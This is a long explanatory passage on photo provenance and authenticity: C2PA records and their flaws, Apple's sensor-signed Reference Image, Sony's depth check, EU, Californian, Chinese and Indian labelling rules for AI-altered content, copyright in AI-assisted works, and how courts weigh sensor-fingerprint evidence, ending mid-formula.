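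The reviewer suggests treating a picture as suspect if its metadata list a Pixel 10 but it has no provenance record. The missing record is a useful clue if the file came directly from the phone. If the file came through a website or an app, an ordinary upload may have removed the record.

C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and use the picture to find it. A watermark can carry an identifying number that survives resizing. Without a watermark, software can search for pictures with similar content, but such matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person check them. The lookup works only if the picture's creator or publisher stored a copy and the viewer has an app that can find it. Google Photos does not read records stored apart from the file.

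### Can people trust the signers?

Anyone who accepts a record also relies on the signer to protect its key and on the viewer's app to check the signature properly. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found weaknesses in both. In one case, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made the signature worthless. When the researchers checked the image later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

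Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone could replace a record's timestamp undetected. The hash does not cover some information, such as the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, so that people can remove it later for privacy, but this also lets someone change it without invalidating the record.

A photograph's provenance record can fail validation even when nobody has attacked it. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later. The file had not changed, and C2PA's specification says that a new photograph's record "would remain valid indefinitely". Expired certificates cause some of these failures. The Pixel 10 reduces the risk by adding its own trusted timestamp, even when the phone is offline, which shows that it signed the picture while the certificate was valid.

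The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until its designers fix these problems. They add that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products. The study shows what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often forged records circulate, and the researchers say the Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of their suggestions. Fixing the remaining faults would make forgery harder, but the record of a phone photograph would still begin with a picture the phone had already processed, which is Apple's objection to the standard.

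## Can the sensor's own reading serve as the standard of authenticity?

In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an alternative to C2PA that moves the first signature to the sensor. In this camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max, the sensor signs its raw readings before any other part of the phone handles them. Apple's servers can then turn the signed readings into a viewable reference image, which the user keeps beside the ordinary photograph.

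Apple argues that signing a photograph only once it is finished is too late, because by then the readings have travelled from the sensor to the processor and the phone's software has reworked them. An attacker could feed false pixel data into the connection between sensor and processor, or take over the operating system and replace the picture just before signing. The result would still carry a valid signature, so a viewer could not tell that anything was wrong. Signing only the raw readings doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can view them properly without demosaicing and lens correction, and any such change breaks the signature. Apple therefore splits the job between the phone and its servers.

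### From the shutter to the signed picture

Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS has argued for more than a decade that cameras should have a mode of this kind. He helped develop apps that record proof of where footage came from, and later worked on the guiding principles for C2PA. Apple briefed him before the launch. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, and Apple's own paper describe these steps:

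1. On the factory line, each sensor generates its own pair of cryptographic keys. It never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public one.
2. When the user selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a strict state in which its built-in software cannot alter the pixel data. It does no demosaicing, tone mapping or compression.
3. At the moment of capture, the sensor signs the pixel values, its own metadata and the phone's most recent timestamp. A separate security chip signs the values that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the boundaries of any digital zoom.
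4. The phone obtains a second timestamp and stores the whole bundle as a "digital negative".
5. If the user decides to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing personal data on its servers. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, and demosaic, tone-map and compress the picture. Apple then signs the result.

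In the Photos app, the user can switch between the ordinary photograph and the reference image. If the user has erased a stranger from the photograph, the stranger still appears in the reference image.

The two timestamps prevent different kinds of false dating. Suppose the phone received its latest timestamp at 14:02, took the photograph at 14:09 and obtained the second timestamp at 14:10. The photograph contains the first timestamp, which did not exist before 14:02, so nobody can pass off an older picture as new. The second timestamp shows that the file existed by 14:10, so nobody can take a picture next week and date it to today. Apple guarantees only that the capture fell between those two times.

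The phone requests a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average, though the interval depends on the network. The mode also works offline, but less precisely. A hiker who loses signal at nine, photographs a rockfall at one and regains signal at six can prove only that the photo was taken within those nine hours. A forger could disconnect the phone to get the same nine hours, but the record would include the wide window.

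### What the design counts as authentic

Apple requires a reference image to show faithfully what the sensor captured, and requires every step from the raw pixels to the viewable picture to be publicly verifiable. This amounts to a definition. If *x* is the signed reading, *m* the signed metadata and *D* the development software, an authentic picture is

R = D(x, m)

and nothing else counts. The wings that a generative zoom paints onto a distant airliner fail the test, because neither the reading nor a fixed development step contains them. So does the artificial blur in a portrait, and so does a group photograph blended from several moments. Most people would call all three photographs.

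The definition is therefore far narrower than everyday usage, but ordinary photographs don't have to meet it. Apple still processes them as before and gives the viewer something to compare them with. The method by Masud and colleagues has a similar purpose. It stores enough data to undo a camera's last AI step, while Apple's goes back to the start of the image pipeline.

However, viewers have to compare the two pictures by eye, and the pictures will differ nearly everywhere in noise, contrast and colour. A viewer who wonders whether a person is missing will find the answer at once, but may never look at one letter on a sign without a reason to doubt it.

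It is more doubtful whether the public can verify the development step. Apple says experts can examine the software. *Nachweislich echte Fotos*, a summary of Apple's paper on the German site MacTechNews, reports that Apple will let security researchers inspect the code but will not publish it. The summary adds that the process is repeatable, so the same negative always gives the same picture.

Researchers examined Private Cloud Compute before Apple used it for photographs. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that most of its specifications were public but that it had no reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, an outsider can compile the published source code and confirm that the result is identical to the running program. Without one, a researcher has to work backwards from the finished program, which takes far more skill and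 time.

Repeating the development also requires the negative. Once the user develops it, the phone moves it to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the user recovers it. A photographer who keeps the negative may not want to hand it over, because it carries signatures specific to one phone. Nearly every viewer will rely on Apple's signature, and only a photographer in a serious dispute is likely to have the negative checked again.

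### A signed photograph of a screen

The most obvious attack works without breaking the cryptography. Someone generates a picture, displays it on a good monitor and photographs the monitor in Reference mode. The sensor signs a true reading of the light that reached it, Apple develops and signs the result, and the generated scene has a valid reference image. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised this objection soon after Apple published the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

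As a second check, Apple uses an AI model to score how well the raw data matches the physical characteristics it expects from its sensors. This check seems aimed at data that never came from a sensor, but a photograph of a monitor does come from a real, working sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the analysis also looks for photographed screens, although makers of specialist capture apps have included such checks for some time. Apple keeps the model private, which he considers defensible because publishing it would help attackers.

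The timestamps make the attack harder when the image has to show an event from a known time. A forger who wants a reference image of this morning's explosion has to generate the picture and photograph it within the recorded window. The timestamps don't help with a scene that could have happened at any time, such as a politician in a hotel lobby.

Sony's Camera Verify adds depth information to the C2PA signature that some Sony cameras attach to a picture, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. Because a monitor is flat, the depth data can show whether the camera photographed a physical scene or an image on a screen.

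Some simple geometry shows where such a test is strong. A camera can estimate depth by comparing two views from slightly different positions, for example through opposite sides of the lens. If the positions are a distance *b* apart and the lens has focal length *f*, a point at distance *Z* shifts between the two views by about

s = f·b / Z

With a 50-millimetre lens and two views 15 millimetres apart, a person 2 metres away shifts by 0.375 millimetres on the sensor between views, and a wall 3 metres away shifts by 0.25. If each pixel is 5 micrometres wide, the difference is 25 pixels, which is easy to measure. For buildings at 200 and 300 metres, the difference is a quarter of a pixel, so a real skyline looks almost as flat as a poster. Measuring absolute distance still helps, since a monitor on a desk is much closer than a skyline, but a forger could put a lens in front of the monitor to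 make it appear distant. Documents and paintings are the hardest subjects because the originals are flat too.

| | Apple Reference Image | Sony Camera Verify |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera signs | Raw pixel values, inside the sensor | The photograph, with a C2PA record and depth data |
| Evidence against a photographed screen | None that Apple has specified | Depth data |
| Link to the device | The same Apple signature on every reference image | Record can include the camera's serial number |
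| Cameras at launch | Main camera of two phones | Five professional and enthusiast models, as a beta |
| Where others check it | Photos app, or other apps that add support | Sony's validation website, through a shared link |

The two designs address different weaknesses, and a camera could combine them. An iPhone already uses Apple's software to estimate depth for portraits, but because software produces the estimate, it would not have the same protection as the pixels.

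Depth data cannot expose a staged scene, because actors in a real street have real depth. A signature cannot expose one either. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) notes that Apple's system cannot detect a staged event or a true photograph presented misleadingly.

### One company vouches for every picture

Apple certifies the sensor's key, issues both timestamps, develops the negative, runs the fraud check and signs the result, so a serious fault at Apple could put every reference image in doubt. A C2PA record also depends on its signer, but many companies can sign, and the failure of one leaves the others' records intact.

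Apple chose this arrangement partly to protect photographers. A C2PA record can tie a picture to a particular device or person, which is dangerous for someone photographing police violence. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the signatures don't show whether two images came from the same phone. Gregory counts this separation of trust from identity among the design's main strengths. He also credits its protection of the raw data, which he considers the most reliable yet, and its ability to recover from failure.

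But the photographer's anonymity now depends on Apple's servers, another of the developers' objections reported by InfoQ. The negative sent to those servers is specific to one phone. 9to5Mac, describing code in a test version of iOS 27, reports that Apple designed the system so that the company cannot see the raw photograph and receives only certain sensor information and metadata. Users have to trust either that design or the researchers who inspect it.

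The sensor fingerprint could also undermine anonymity. Even if signatures look the same, the pixels can still differ. An examiner would expect the fingerprint to be clearest in a lightly processed picture, which is why raw reference images restored matching on the Galaxy S10. Someone who publishes dozens of reference images under a pseudonym and family photographs under their own name might give an investigator enough to connect the two names. Apple's servers could remove the fingerprint, but that would alter the pixels more than a viewable picture requires.

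Apple's ability to recover from failure also gives it considerable power, because it can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor. Gregory explains that the fraud model keeps a running score for each sensor, and that Apple can revoke all of a sensor's pictures if they drift too far from what the hardware should produce. The cryptographic result, valid or invalid, therefore depends partly on a probability. To use invented numbers, if ten million people used the mode and the score led Apple to wrongly revoke the images from one sensor in 100,000, a hundred honest photographers would lose the proof for every reference image they had made. They could not examine the model behind that decision. A privacy notice in the test software also allowed Apple to refuse or revoke an authentication, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026).

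Revocation works only if the viewer's app checks for it. Apple can make its own Photos app check, but other apps may not, as happened with Nikon's revoked certificate.

### Who can make a reference image

Someone who witnesses a car crash can take a reference image only if they own one of two expensive phones, use the main camera and switch to Reference mode before taking the picture. Nobody can add the proof afterwards, because the sensor must sign the reading during capture. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, told Axios (*Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*, 2026) that significant adoption would take time because people need new hardware and must choose the mode. He still considered it important that a company of Apple's size had taken up the problem.

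Google made the opposite choice for the Pixel 10, which attaches a weaker record to every JPEG. If one phone photograph in fifty came from an iPhone with Reference mode, and its owner used the mode one time in a hundred, one photograph in 5,000 would have a reference image. The lack of one would be almost no evidence against the other 4,999, so their owners would not come under suspicion, though they would also have no proof of authenticity.

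The limitation to the main camera matters most for distant subjects. At 20x digital zoom, a 48-megapixel sensor uses only 120,000 of its pixels, the same number as the Pixel 10 Pro's telephoto camera uses at 100x. A reference image would show the airliner as a blur.

Location restricts the mode further. According to a footnote in Apple's launch announcement, Apple Reference Image would not be available in China at first because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners could not capture reference images at launch, but people with the new operating systems could develop and view them. *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos*, another MacTechNews article, notes that Apple gave a reason for the restriction in China but not for the one in the EU. On 13 October 2026, the Dutch site Appletips reported that capture was still unavailable in the EU.

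### Is the minimum processing neutral?

A raw file has no single correct appearance. Software has to interpret it before anyone can view it, and PetaPixel's *Apple's RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade* (2026) reports that this involves artistic as well as technical decisions.

Tone mapping shows how much room there is, even with a rule that adds nothing. Let *L* be the brightness of a point as a fraction of the maximum, and suppose the software displays it as

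L_out = L^γ

A man standing in a dark doorway is 1 percent as bright as the sunlit wall beside him. Software sets his brightness on the screen by raising that fraction to the power γ. With γ = 1, he appears at 1 percent of the screen's full brightness. Using γ = 2/3 lifts the shadows and shows him at 4.6 percent, so viewers will probably notice him. Using γ = 1.2 adds contrast and shows him at 0.4 percent, so he may vanish into the doorway. All three pictures come from the same signed reading by a simple rule that any expert could inspect.

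Publishing the processing therefore shows which tone curve was chosen, but it doesn't make that choice neutral. It still helps because everyone's pictures go through the same software, so photographers cannot pick a curve to suit their story, and an examiner who knows the curve can allow for it. Photographers can still choose where to stand, when to press the shutter and how long to expose. A short exposure can make dusk look like night, although the phone's security chip signs the exposure setting.

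Demosaicing raises the same question, because it relies on estimates and Apple has moved towards making them with trained models. RedShark News' *Apple RAW 9 brings machine learning denoising to Core Image* reports that the company's 2026 raw engine builds machine-learning noise reduction into the demosaicing step. If the servers used this engine for reference images, a network would estimate part of each one. The network might be more accurate than a classical formula, and experts could still rerun it and get the same picture. But they could not work out what it does to a faint letter by reading its millions of weights, as they could by reading a formula. Whether the processing can add detail would then depend on how Apple trained the network, as it does for a night mode.

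### Would a witness have seen the same thing?

Apple describes a reference image as showing "what the sensor saw", which suggests that the sensor is like an onlooker. The comparison works well for the contents of a scene. If a person, a weapon or a number plate appears in the image, the sensor recorded light from something in front of the camera, which a witness could also have seen. The reference image also records a single moment, whereas a phone may assemble a group photograph using each person's smile from a different second.

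An ordinary processed photograph often looks more like what a witness saw than the sensor's raw reading does. The brain discounts the colour of the light, so a raw reading made under a yellow lamp matches what the witness saw only after white balance. A witness can also look from a shaded face to a bright window and see both. A single exposure may lose one of them, but a phone can keep both by merging frames.

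In the dark, a reference image, a night-mode picture and what a person sees can all differ. Gregory's account of the mode that produces reference images includes no merging of frames, which suggests that each image comes from one exposure and would be much noisier than a merged picture. That noise might hide a figure that a person with dark-adapted eyes could have seen. The phone's night mode might show the same figure clearly, wearing a red coat, though nobody standing there could have made out the colour. Either picture can mislead someone who wants to know how visible the figure was.

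## Where do laws draw the line between editing and generating?

Apple's reference image leaves out everything a phone adds after the sensor's reading. Legislators have been less strict. Most accept that software alters ordinary pictures and texts, and try to separate routine changes from those the public should know about.

The most detailed attempt to draw this line is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to mark the images, audio, video and text that the system generates or manipulates. The mark must be readable by software, and people must have a way to check for it. Deployers, who use AI professionally, must visibly label deep fakes and some published texts. A phone maker must therefore mark a generated picture, but an owner who shares it with friends does not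 have to label it.

### What counts as standard editing?

The marking duty does not apply to an AI system to the extent that it performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission approved guidelines on how to apply these exemptions, set out in its *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But in an analysis of an earlier draft, published by Conventus Law (2026), the law firm Bird & Bird expects national authorities to follow them closely.

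The guidelines define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, for example by improving its grammar, quality or format, without generating new content. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. For the second exemption, the provider has to judge each case by factors such as the type of content and how the edit affects its meaning.

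The exemptions apply to individual outputs, so an app that can both remove red-eye and swap faces has to mark only the face swaps. Human involvement does not exempt an output. A photograph of a real street counts as synthetic content if AI has manipulated part of it beyond standard editing.

The Commission changed its mind about several edits between the draft of 8 May and the July text. The draft's position in this table comes from a summary by the law firm Covington (2026):

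| Change made by AI | May draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | No mark | No mark if the meaning and substance stay the same |
| Minor colour adjustment | No mark | No mark |
| Grammar and spelling correction | No mark | No mark |
| Translation | Mark | No mark |
| Colourising a black-and-white picture | Mark | No mark |
| Removing an object | Mark | Mark if it changes the meaning and substance |
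| Summarising a text | Mark | Mark |

The most striking change concerns translation. The July text lists machine translation beside spellchecking, even though the software chooses every word, while paraphrasing needs a mark if it changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. If a German speaker writes an essay in German and has AI translate it into English, the result needs no mark. If the same person writes the essay in clumsy English and has AI rewrite it thoroughly, the result needs a mark, even though the ideas and the share of machine wording may be the same.

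The exemption also leaves a gap, because someone could have AI reword an English draft by translating it into German and back, and neither translation would require a mark. Translation companies benefit from a broad exemption, but Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation* (2026) warns customers that a translation can fall outside it if they ask for substantial rewriting or a change of style.

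Colourising is a similar case, because a grey photograph does not contain the information needed to recover its colours. A common formula for converting colour to grey is

grey = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue

In a black-and-white photo, a crimson with red, green and blue values of 200, 50 and 97 and a bright blue with values of 40, 100 and 255 both become a grey of about 100. A model that colourises a soldier's armband has to guess between them from the rest of the picture. Demosaicing also estimates colours, but it uses neighbouring pixels that measured them. The guidelines require a mark for altering a person's skin colour, but it is unclear whether colourising an old portrait, which assigns a skin colour, counts as altering it.

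The guidelines also exempt "edge image completion" and filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions, though both fit poorly with the rule that standard editing generates nothing new. Apple's Extend tool, which adds scenery beyond the original border, seems close to both. Under IPTC's vocabulary for provenance records, however, extending a picture with a generative model is an edit "using generative AI". A photograph extended this way could therefore carry an AI label in its C2PA record but need no mark under EU law.

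Whether removing an object changes a photograph's substance depends on what the object meant. Erasing a stranger from the edge of a wedding photograph probably changes nothing of substance, but erasing a minister's business partner from a group photograph would. The tool works the same way in both cases and usually cannot tell who is in the picture. The guidelines exempt blurring faces and deleting a background that is visible in the original file, although a deleted background can also matter, for instance if it showed where the picture was taken.

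### Night mode and generative zoom under the EU rule

The guidelines' examples don't include night mode or digital zoom, so a phone maker has to apply the general test to these features.

Night mode is mostly exempt, because noise reduction, lightening and sharpening for clarity are all on the list of exempt edits. Some of the processing may not even count as AI manipulation, since the guidelines exclude simple data processing and mere recordings of the physical world. Averaging aligned frames by a fixed formula seems closer to simple data processing than to generation. A neural network that removes noise is harder to classify, but it would still be exempt as long as it doesn't change the meaning of the picture.

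Extreme lightening needs a mark if it changes the meaning, intent or message of the content, but the phone has to add any mark when it saves the file, before the picture is used. A night-mode picture of a pedestrian, for example, may mislead only if somebody later uses it to show how visible the person was.

Generative zoom has a weaker claim to the exemption. A phone maker could point out that the guidelines exempt sharpening and filling in pixels "for enhanced clarity", but Google describes its zoom model as filling in missing information, which sounds like generating new content. In tests by Masud and colleagues, enhancement also turned "mail" into "mall", which changed the meaning of the input.

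A provider cannot easily separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of one phone model take a million generative zoom photographs and the software changes a letter, number or other important detail in 2 percent of them. If the maker marks none, 20,000 altered pictures circulate unmarked, but if it marks them all, 980,000 pictures carry a mark they may not need. The phone could run text recognition before and after enhancement and mark pictures where the results differ, but at 100x zoom the original text is often too blurred to read.

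Marking everything is legally safer, since the exemption removes the duty to mark but doesn't forbid marking. Google already records zooms beyond 30x as edited with AI tools. But a platform can later turn the mark into a visible label, as Meta did in 2024 with photographs that people had only retouched.

Because of these choices, unmarked items in the EU can legally include untouched photographs, brightened night scenes, colourised portraits, extended landscapes and machine translations. A researcher who used unmarked items as the reference class for human work would include all of these.

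### When the audience must see a label

A machine-readable mark does not satisfy the separate duty to label deep fakes, because people should not need a tool to notice the label. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under the guidelines, "existing" includes a realistic person who never lived, and content can be a deep fake whatever the deployer intended.

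To apply this definition, the European Commission distinguishes authenticity from truthfulness. It describes content as authentic if its source or creation process is what it is presented as, and truthful if it is factually correct. A news agency that published an airliner photograph with generated wings might therefore have to label it even if the aircraft, airport and date were all correct, because the image is presented as a photograph.

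Small changes do not turn a photograph into a deep fake. Depending on context, the guidelines' possible examples include removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting and reducing noise. The guidelines are stricter about journalism, where substantial AI editing of background details beyond normal editorial practice may affect how authentic the picture seems. Advertisers may replace the background behind a real car, provided the result does not mislead buyers about the car.

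For text, the need for a visible label depends on responsibility rather than authorship. Deployers must label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if a competent person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publication. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-generated summary without a visible label if its editor checks the substance and not only the spelling. The provider of the AI system must still mark the summary in a machine-readable form.

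This rule would rarely apply to the disputed novels, since a horror story does not inform the public about a matter of public interest. A self-published book on climate change would need a label if AI generated it and nobody reviewed it. The Authors Guild's private certificate has a different test, which AI-written sentences would fail even if an editor approved them.

### What the Code of Practice adds for edited work

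The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the code appeared on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate. It had 266 signatories by 18 November. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among those that signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026).

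Signatories generally have to mark images, audio and video with both an invisible watermark and signed metadata stating whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the code's description of the metadata, although the code does not name it. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs none. Most suggested replies on a phone would be too short to need a watermark, even if someone assembled a long message from them.

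Under the code, AI editors should also keep any earlier metadata they can recognise in a marked picture, so a generated picture's origin stays on record after a routine edit.

Disclosing the extent of an edit is mostly optional. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage providers to record the type of operation, such as object removal, and to combine several operations in a single marker. A detection tool may also report what proportion of the content AI changed and where. For visible labels, deployers are encouraged to add "modified" or "generated" beside "AI" and to specify what changed, such as a face. Only the "AI" acronym is compulsory, so viewers can't tell from it whether a photograph has one altered face or is wholly generated until they find the label's second layer.

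Under the code, detectors that don't rely on marks are an optional way to recognise content after someone has stripped its marks. The drafters did not consider these detectors mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, and providers that offer them may limit access to verified experts. The law therefore depends mainly on marks that cooperative companies insert, and does little about generators whose makers ignore it.

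### Deadlines and fines

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the EU market on or after that date. A late amendment gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026, which has now passed. The amendment did not delay the deep-fake and text-labelling duties. Pictures generated before August do not need marks or labels, but a text on a matter of public interest that AI wrote before August needs a label if a deployer publishes it later without the required review.

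The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The final guidelines came less than two weeks before the first deadline, so Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) expects that many businesses will have to revisit their earlier assessments.

### California, China and India

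Other jurisdictions place the line elsewhere:

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers written text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Routine edits | Exempt if the meaning stays substantially the same | No specific exemption | Visible label mainly for generation or significant change | Exempt if made in good faith and without material alteration |
| Specific duty on camera makers | No | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
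| Start date in the rules | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 for AI providers | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024 and applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users a visible one, and supply a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered a piece of content. The hidden disclosure names the provider and the system and gives the time the system created or altered the content.

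SB 942 has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for standard editing. Instead, coverage depends largely on the type of tool. The law does not cover a conventional noise filter, because the filter is not a generative AI system, but it might cover a light touch-up by a popular image generator. The touch-up's status is unclear because the duty to insert a disclosure refers to content that a system "created", while other parts of the law refer to content "created or altered". The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

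A second law, AB 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also requires large online platforms, from 2027, to check files for standard provenance data and show users when that data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users include a hidden disclosure in what they capture, and must switch it on by default, as far as technically feasible.

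The camera disclosure gives the manufacturer, the device and the time. It does not have to list the processing inside the phone, so it could be accurate for both an unprocessed photograph and one taken with a generative zoom. A platform that displays this disclosure as evidence of capture would treat both pictures the same, unless the manufacturer volunteers more detail or the zoom counts as a generative system under the other part of the law.

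China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* came into force on 1 September 2025, together with a compulsory technical standard. Providers must put hidden labels in the metadata of generated or synthesised files. They must also add visible labels where a service could confuse the public, for example by imitating a person's writing, significantly changing a face or voice, or otherwise generating or significantly changing information.

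The earlier rules that the measures build on list image enhancement and restoration as "deep synthesis" techniques, so a phone's AI enhancement could fall within their general scope. The need for a visible label would depend on whether the change was significant and could mislead people. Neither condition gives camera makers a precise limit.

Chinese platforms must also sort uploads by the strength of the evidence. They label a file as AI-generated if its metadata confirms this, as possibly generated if the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform itself finds signs of generation. The last category relies on detection, so the same uncertainty about heavily processed phone photographs applies. But viewers can at least see from the wording that the platform is inferring the origin.

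India has the clearest exemption for routine edits. Its amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover audio and pictures that portray a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. They exclude routine or good-faith enhancement, colour adjustment, noise reduction, compression and similar edits that do not materially alter the substance, context or meaning. Edits that improve accessibility, clarity or translation are also exempt if they do not alter any material part.

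Services that let people create synthetic material must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent provenance data. The largest social media companies must also ask users to declare synthetic uploads and take technical steps to verify the answers. Because the rules depend on the portrayal of people and events, a smoother background in a night photograph should pass, while a generated figure in the background should not. A zoom that alters a distant aircraft's wings is an uncertain case, because the wings may or may not be material to the event.

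### Copyright and the person's contribution

Copyright depends on whether a person determined a work's expressive elements, such as its particular words, composition or colours. A transparency mark records that AI took part, so a work can carry one and still qualify for copyright.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office found that existing law was sufficient and that using AI as a tool does not prevent copyright protection. But someone who only writes prompts does not usually control the output of current generators enough to be its author. The Office's example was a prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the generator, which also added a human hand that nobody had asked for.

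A person can have copyright in parts of a work made with AI. If an artist puts a drawing into a generator and the drawing remains visible in the output, the artist's contribution stays protected. Copyright also covers a person's creative changes to generated material and creative selection and arrangement of it. It does not cover the generated elements themselves, and applicants for registration must disclose and exclude any that are more than trivial.

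American courts have recognised a photographer's choices as authorship since *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* in 1884, which concerned a posed portrait of Oscar Wilde. Noise reduction on a phone does not take those choices away. With a generative zoom, the photographer would presumably still own the framing and timing of the airliner picture but have no claim to the exact shape of the generated wings. This would rarely matter in practice, because someone who copied the photograph would usually copy the protected parts too.

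If an author has AI translate an essay, the guidelines on the EU's marking rule do not require a mark on the translation, but the author's copyright probably covers only the original expression, not the new wording the AI produced. The two rules do not conflict, because marking protects readers from being misled, while copyright rewards human creativity.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to copyright a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming a machine as its sole author. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author in the first instance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had credited only the machine, the appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute when a person and a machine make a work together.

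*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* by giving the image generator Midjourney at least 624 prompts and then editing the result in Photoshop. The image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it after Allen declined to exclude the generated material from his claim. He sued in Colorado in September 2024 and asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in August 2025. The court had not ruled by early 2026.

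Allen argues that his repeated prompts carried out his own artistic vision. The Copyright Office compares revising a prompt many times to rolling the dice again, because the person still doesn't control how the system turns each instruction into a picture. If the court sided with Allen, someone could be the legal author of an image that was neither photographed nor drawn by hand, and the image would still need an AI mark in Europe.

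## What happens when these photographs and test results reach a court?

Copyright law is concerned with who made a picture's creative choices. A court that receives a photograph as evidence must decide three other things: whether it is the photograph the witness says it is, whether it shows what was there, and, if an expert tested it, whether the expert's method is reliable. A photograph can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a 100x zoom picture of an airliner can be the same file that the witness's phone saved and still show wings of the wrong shape.

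American federal courts first consider whether an item is authentic, under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the item, called the proponent, needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the proponent claims. Someone who was present can usually supply this by testifying that the photograph fairly shows the scene. If nobody was watching, as with a security camera, the proponent can show that the system produces an accurate result.

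The jury mostly decides the second question, after hearing both sides. But under Rule 403 a judge can exclude a picture if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

Rule 702 sets a higher standard for the third question. The party offering the expert must persuade the judge that the expert more likely than not used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its known error rate is and whether specialists accept it. Some states, including Washington, use the older *Frye* test, which depends on whether specialists generally accept the method.

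Canada has a similarly low threshold for authenticating electronic documents, but the Alberta Court of Appeal dealt more directly with altered pictures in *R. v. Bulldog* (2015). It held that the party offering a video must show that it represents the events accurately enough, and need not prove that nobody altered it. That test suits phone photographs well, since software has altered all of them.

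### Which error rate may a fingerprint expert quote?

In *United States v. Railey* (2011), a federal court in Alabama allowed sensor-fingerprint testimony under the *Daubert* standard. At that time, an expert could reasonably quote the 2009 Flickr test's false match rate, about one in 42,000, for the cameras in use.

*Railey* does not settle whether the method works on a phone from 2020 or 2026, because Rule 702 also requires that the method be reliably applied to the facts of the case. Those facts include the phone model, its software version and the shooting mode.

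The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a match is if the suspected camera took the photograph than if another camera did. With the 2009 figures, it was about 41,000. Loison and colleagues' results for an iPhone 17 Pro Max running iOS 26.1 give a ratio of only about 2 with the usual score and about 19 with their corrected score. For the first software version of the Galaxy S25 Ultra, the ratios were 6 and 9.

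These low ratios come from a small test of the hardest case, phones of the same model and software version. A score far above the threshold would be stronger evidence, as would a match where the only other candidate was an unrelated camera. But an expert who quotes one in 42,000 for a recent phone is using a rate that nobody has measured for that phone.

Measuring such a rate takes many phones. If a test of *n* independent comparisons produces no false matches, the true rate could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be as high as about

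3 / n

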